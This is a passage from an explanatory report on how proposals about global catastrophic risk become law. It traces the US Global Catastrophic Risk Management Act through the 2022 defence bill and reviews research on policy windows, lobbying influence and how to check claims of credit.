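The choice of programme depends partly on nationality and subject. TechCongress accepts only American citizens and some immigrants who arrived as children, so most foreigners have to consider European programmes, research fellowships or other American programmes. Specialists in hazards other than AI and disease may be better suited to the long-established scientific fellowships. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists one from the Geological Society of America, which would suit a volcanologist.

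## How a proposal becomes policy, and how often it works

Most proposals fail. Members of the US Congress introduced about 15,000 bills in 2021 and 2022, and 362 of them, roughly one in forty, became law. That count excludes proposals that legislators folded into larger bills, as they did with the GCRMA, and rules that agencies write under powers they already have, such as the screening conditions for synthetic DNA.

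### From research to a rule

A proposal usually has to get through six stages, though not always in this order:

1. **Framing.** Someone turns the research into a problem that a particular official could solve. A minister can do little with the finding that large eruptions are fairly common, but can act on the news that nobody is planning for a failed harvest.
2. **Drafting.** Someone writes down who must do what, and by when.
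3. **Sponsorship.** A legislator or senior official adopts the text, ideally one with power over the relevant committee or department.
4. **A vehicle.** The sponsor finds a bill, budget or regulation that is likely to go through anyway.
5. **Money.** In Congress, one law can authorise a programme, but legislators usually have to provide the money in another.
6. **Oversight.** Somebody checks that the agency did the work.

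Researchers often stop after framing the problem. CSER offered governments 59 ways to understand catastrophic risk better, according to *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019), a Cambridge press release. A legislator would still have to choose one and draft the legislation.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed 247 people involved in health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately, and that policy changes when someone brings the three together during a short period he called a policy window. Windows can close within months, so an advocate who starts drafting a proposal only when one opens may be too late.

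Many opportunities to change policy come after disasters. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful, and become known to the public and officials at the same time. Congress had argued about oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed a major law the next year. Birkland also found that earthquakes led to more policy work than hurricanes, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals ready.

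People who work on global catastrophes can't wait for one to serve as a focusing event, so they depend on smaller events, such as COVID-19 or the attack on Hugging Face. These draw attention to the kind of disaster that has just happened. One attraction of an all-hazards bill is that a policy window opened by a pandemic can also be used to prepare for volcanic eruptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supports the GCRMA and uses the cost of COVID-19 to argue for preparing for many other catastrophes as well.

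### How the GCRMA passed

Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the bill as S. 4488 on 23 June 2022. They were well placed to advance it, because Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee and Portman was its senior Republican. They wanted the president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days.

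Two House Republicans proposed the same committee. Mark Green offered text close to the Senate bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54*, 2022). Michael McCaul introduced a separate bill on 28 July, which went to a subcommittee the next day and no further, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*.

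The table traces the Senate text from the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) through the Congressional Record (2022) to the U.S. Code.

| Step in 2022 | What the sponsors gained | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August: the Senate committee approves a revised bill | Technical help from agencies; a new assessment every ten years | The one-year deadline for the civilian survival strategy; a separate plan for carrying it out; the list of who must join the exercise |
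| 11 October: Peters and Portman file the text as an amendment to the defence bill | A vehicle that Congress passes every year | The interagency committee; the review of continuity plans; the promise of an unclassified report and a public strategy |
| December: House and Senate negotiators settle the final wording | Passage; a formal role for FEMA's administrator | A review of intelligence and warning systems; the explicit duty to consult academic and private experts; 20 years of a 30-year forecast |

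The missing deadline probably did the most damage. The June version would have given the president a year to write the strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs and another 90 days to plan how to carry it out. In August the senators made the strategy an annex to existing plans and set no deadline for it. It is still unclear whether anyone has written the annex.

Losing the committee also hurt, because a representative of the president would have co-chaired it and could have pressed the Pentagon or the health department for work in a way that the homeland security secretary can't. The Federation of American Scientists had counted on the committee to keep the plans updated and tested. The October wording is also weaker in small ways. The earlier versions called for a description of what the president "will" do to meet basic needs, but the new one changed this to what the federal government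 "should" do.

In return, the sponsors got their proposal into a bill that authorised $847.3 billion for national defence, according to Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022). The House passed the bill by 350 to 80 on 8 December, the Senate passed it by 83 to 11 a week later, and President Biden signed it on 23 December (Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA*). These votes are almost no evidence of support for catastrophic risk policy, because Congress was not going to reject the defence budget over a few pages on asteroids and supervolcanoes.

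S. 4488 itself never reached a vote of the full Senate. The committee formally reported it on 13 December, five days after the House had passed the defence bill, and The Lobby News' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* still lists it as awaiting passage. A researcher who counted bills would record S. 4488 and McCaul's bill as failures and miss the law that was enacted.

The bargain seems to have been worth it. If the final act is worth 30% as much as the bill the committee approved, holding out would have made sense only if the full bill had more than a 30% chance of passing by itself. That seems unlikely, because the Congress was about to end and Portman was about to retire. But the 30% is a guess, and it is too high if nobody ever writes the annex.

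### After the signing

Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and Peters leaves in January 2027, so neither will be there when the second assessment is due in 2033. Legislators who inherit a law have less reason than those who wrote it to press an agency about it.

Global Shield tried to fill this gap with its summit in September 2024, nine months after the first report was due. Founders Pledge gives the group some credit for the new review of continuity plans, which restores part of what Peters and Portman gave up in October 2022. An advocacy group can remind officials of a duty but can't enforce it. The four committees entitled to the assessment can apply more pressure by holding hearings, requesting a GAO audit or attaching a condition to the department's budget.

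### What research says about influence

Studies of lobbying suggest that advocates should expect long periods without policy change. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten of them. The side with more money did not reliably win, but defenders of existing policy had a large advantage.

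Good evidence can change what governments do, at least when the action is cheap. In an experiment, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Municipalities whose mayors heard this were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

Even governments that commission evidence often don't use it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) looked at 73 trials in which American cities tested new wording for their letters and messages. The cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases. The strength of the results hardly predicted adoption, but cities were much more likely to adopt the new wording if they had already been sending that kind of message, because staff only had to change the template.

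This evidence gives some support for putting the GCRMA's strategy into existing federal plans and its test into the existing exercise programme. But the programme may carry on as before, and FEMA's last completed exercise was about a hurricane. Reminder letters are also very different from nuclear diplomacy, so these results are a rough guide at best.

CSER has written down what its own staff learned. Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, describe six projects, including evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on AI, advice to the Cabinet Office and a workshop for diplomats working on the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the advice is practical:

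- Ask officials what they need before starting the research, and time the results for a meeting where someone can use them.
- Win over a few members of Parliament instead of writing to all of them.
- When asking for more money for one thing, consider suggesting what could have less.
- Say plainly when a number is an estimate, so that officials don't mistake it for the result of a calculation.
- Test recommendations on former civil servants.
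- Show politicians that the proposal won't lose them votes.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Rios Rojas and colleagues relied almost entirely on CSER's own researchers and interviewed one policymaker. They chose six successes, so readers can't tell whether failed projects had followed the same advice. The checklist also asks researchers both to communicate uncertainty and to tell stories with emotional appeal. These aims conflict, because officials who hear a frightening story about a 1-in-1,000 risk may forget the odds.

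### Why claims of credit are hard to check

Everyone involved has a reason to claim a success. Charities want to show donors that their money had an effect, and politicians want credit for the idea. British universities also have an incentive, because the national assessment that helps determine their research funding gave a 25% weight to effects outside academia in 2021. For that assessment, CSER claimed that its research and lobbying had led governments and AI companies "around the world" to pay more attention to existential risk. But CSER was one of many groups raising the subject, and the pandemic may also have drawn governments' attention to it. Rios Rojas and colleagues warn that impact is sometimes hard to track, and their checklist for researchers includes the question of what would have happened without them.

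Process tracing is one way to test such a claim. An investigator lists the steps that must have happened if the claim is true, then looks for evidence of each in emails, drafts and interviews. Some evidence can only rule a claim out. For example, Global Shield can't have caused the GCRMA's passage, because Global Shield launched afterwards. Other evidence supports a claim because it would be surprising if the claim were false, such as an early draft into which a congressional aide had pasted a group's wording.

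Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the new continuity review would not exist without Global Shield. The group's calendar shows meetings with congressional staff. Groups hold such meetings whether or not they matter, so the meetings might be only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the probability to 34%. If the investigator then found text pasted from the group's draft, and thought this ten times as likely if the claim is true, the probability would rise to about 84%. Funders' reports usually contain weak evidence like the calendar.

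For example, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the GCRMA, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), cites the Global Challenges Foundation's 2021 report as a source on current risks. This is good evidence that someone on the committee's staff had read the foundation's report. But the committee published its own report in December, months after the senators had drafted the bill, so the staff may have added the citation to support a decision already made.

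Comparing bills that passed with bills that failed can show which factors matter. The Lobby News lists McCaul's bill as identical to S. 4488, yet it died in a subcommittee while a version of the Senate text became law, so the wording can't explain the difference. Much more likely explanations are that the Senate sponsors controlled the committee and that the text was attached to the defence bill, but one pair of bills isn't enough to tell which mattered more. A funder with a longer record could compare every proposal its grantees backed, including the failures, with similar proposals that had no organised support. Even that comparison would overstate advocates' influence, because they tend to back bills that already look likely to pass.

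### How a success on paper can fail

Congress can pass a law without funding it. The October package in the Congressional Record authorised funds for training communities about technological hazards, but not for the GCRMA. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to have almost no effect on revenue and did not estimate what carrying it out would cost agencies. A bill that seems to cost nothing is easier to pass, but it leaves managers with no budget for the work. Ten full-time planners might cost $2 million a year, so having someone make the annex a priority matters more than securing a large sum.

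A report can also go unanswered. The GCRMA requires the secretary to send Congress an assessment and recommendations, but nobody has to reply. The British government normally answers a parliamentary committee's report within about two months, so outsiders can see which ideas ministers rejected. Congress could require departments to do the same and to give a reason for each recommendation they reject.

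Another danger is partisan capture, where an issue becomes so identified with one party that the next government may undo the work simply because of who did it. The GCRMA avoided this by having sponsors from both parties, assigning no blame and regulating no industry. This is harder for proposals that impose real costs. A new administration can also delay a policy without opposing its goal, as happened with the DNA screening rules.

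Secrecy is the hardest of these problems because it is sometimes justified. A public list of the failures that would cripple the country could help an enemy. But classification also hides poor plans and the absence of plans. The version of the GCRMA that the Senate committee approved was a reasonable compromise. It provided for an unclassified report and a public strategy, each with a classified annex if necessary. Wittmann and colleagues found another compromise when they showed that screening software missed redesigned toxins. They published their findings but left the most sensitive data with IBBIS, which decides who may see it. Similarly, governments could let a few cleared outsiders check secret plans and publish their verdict.
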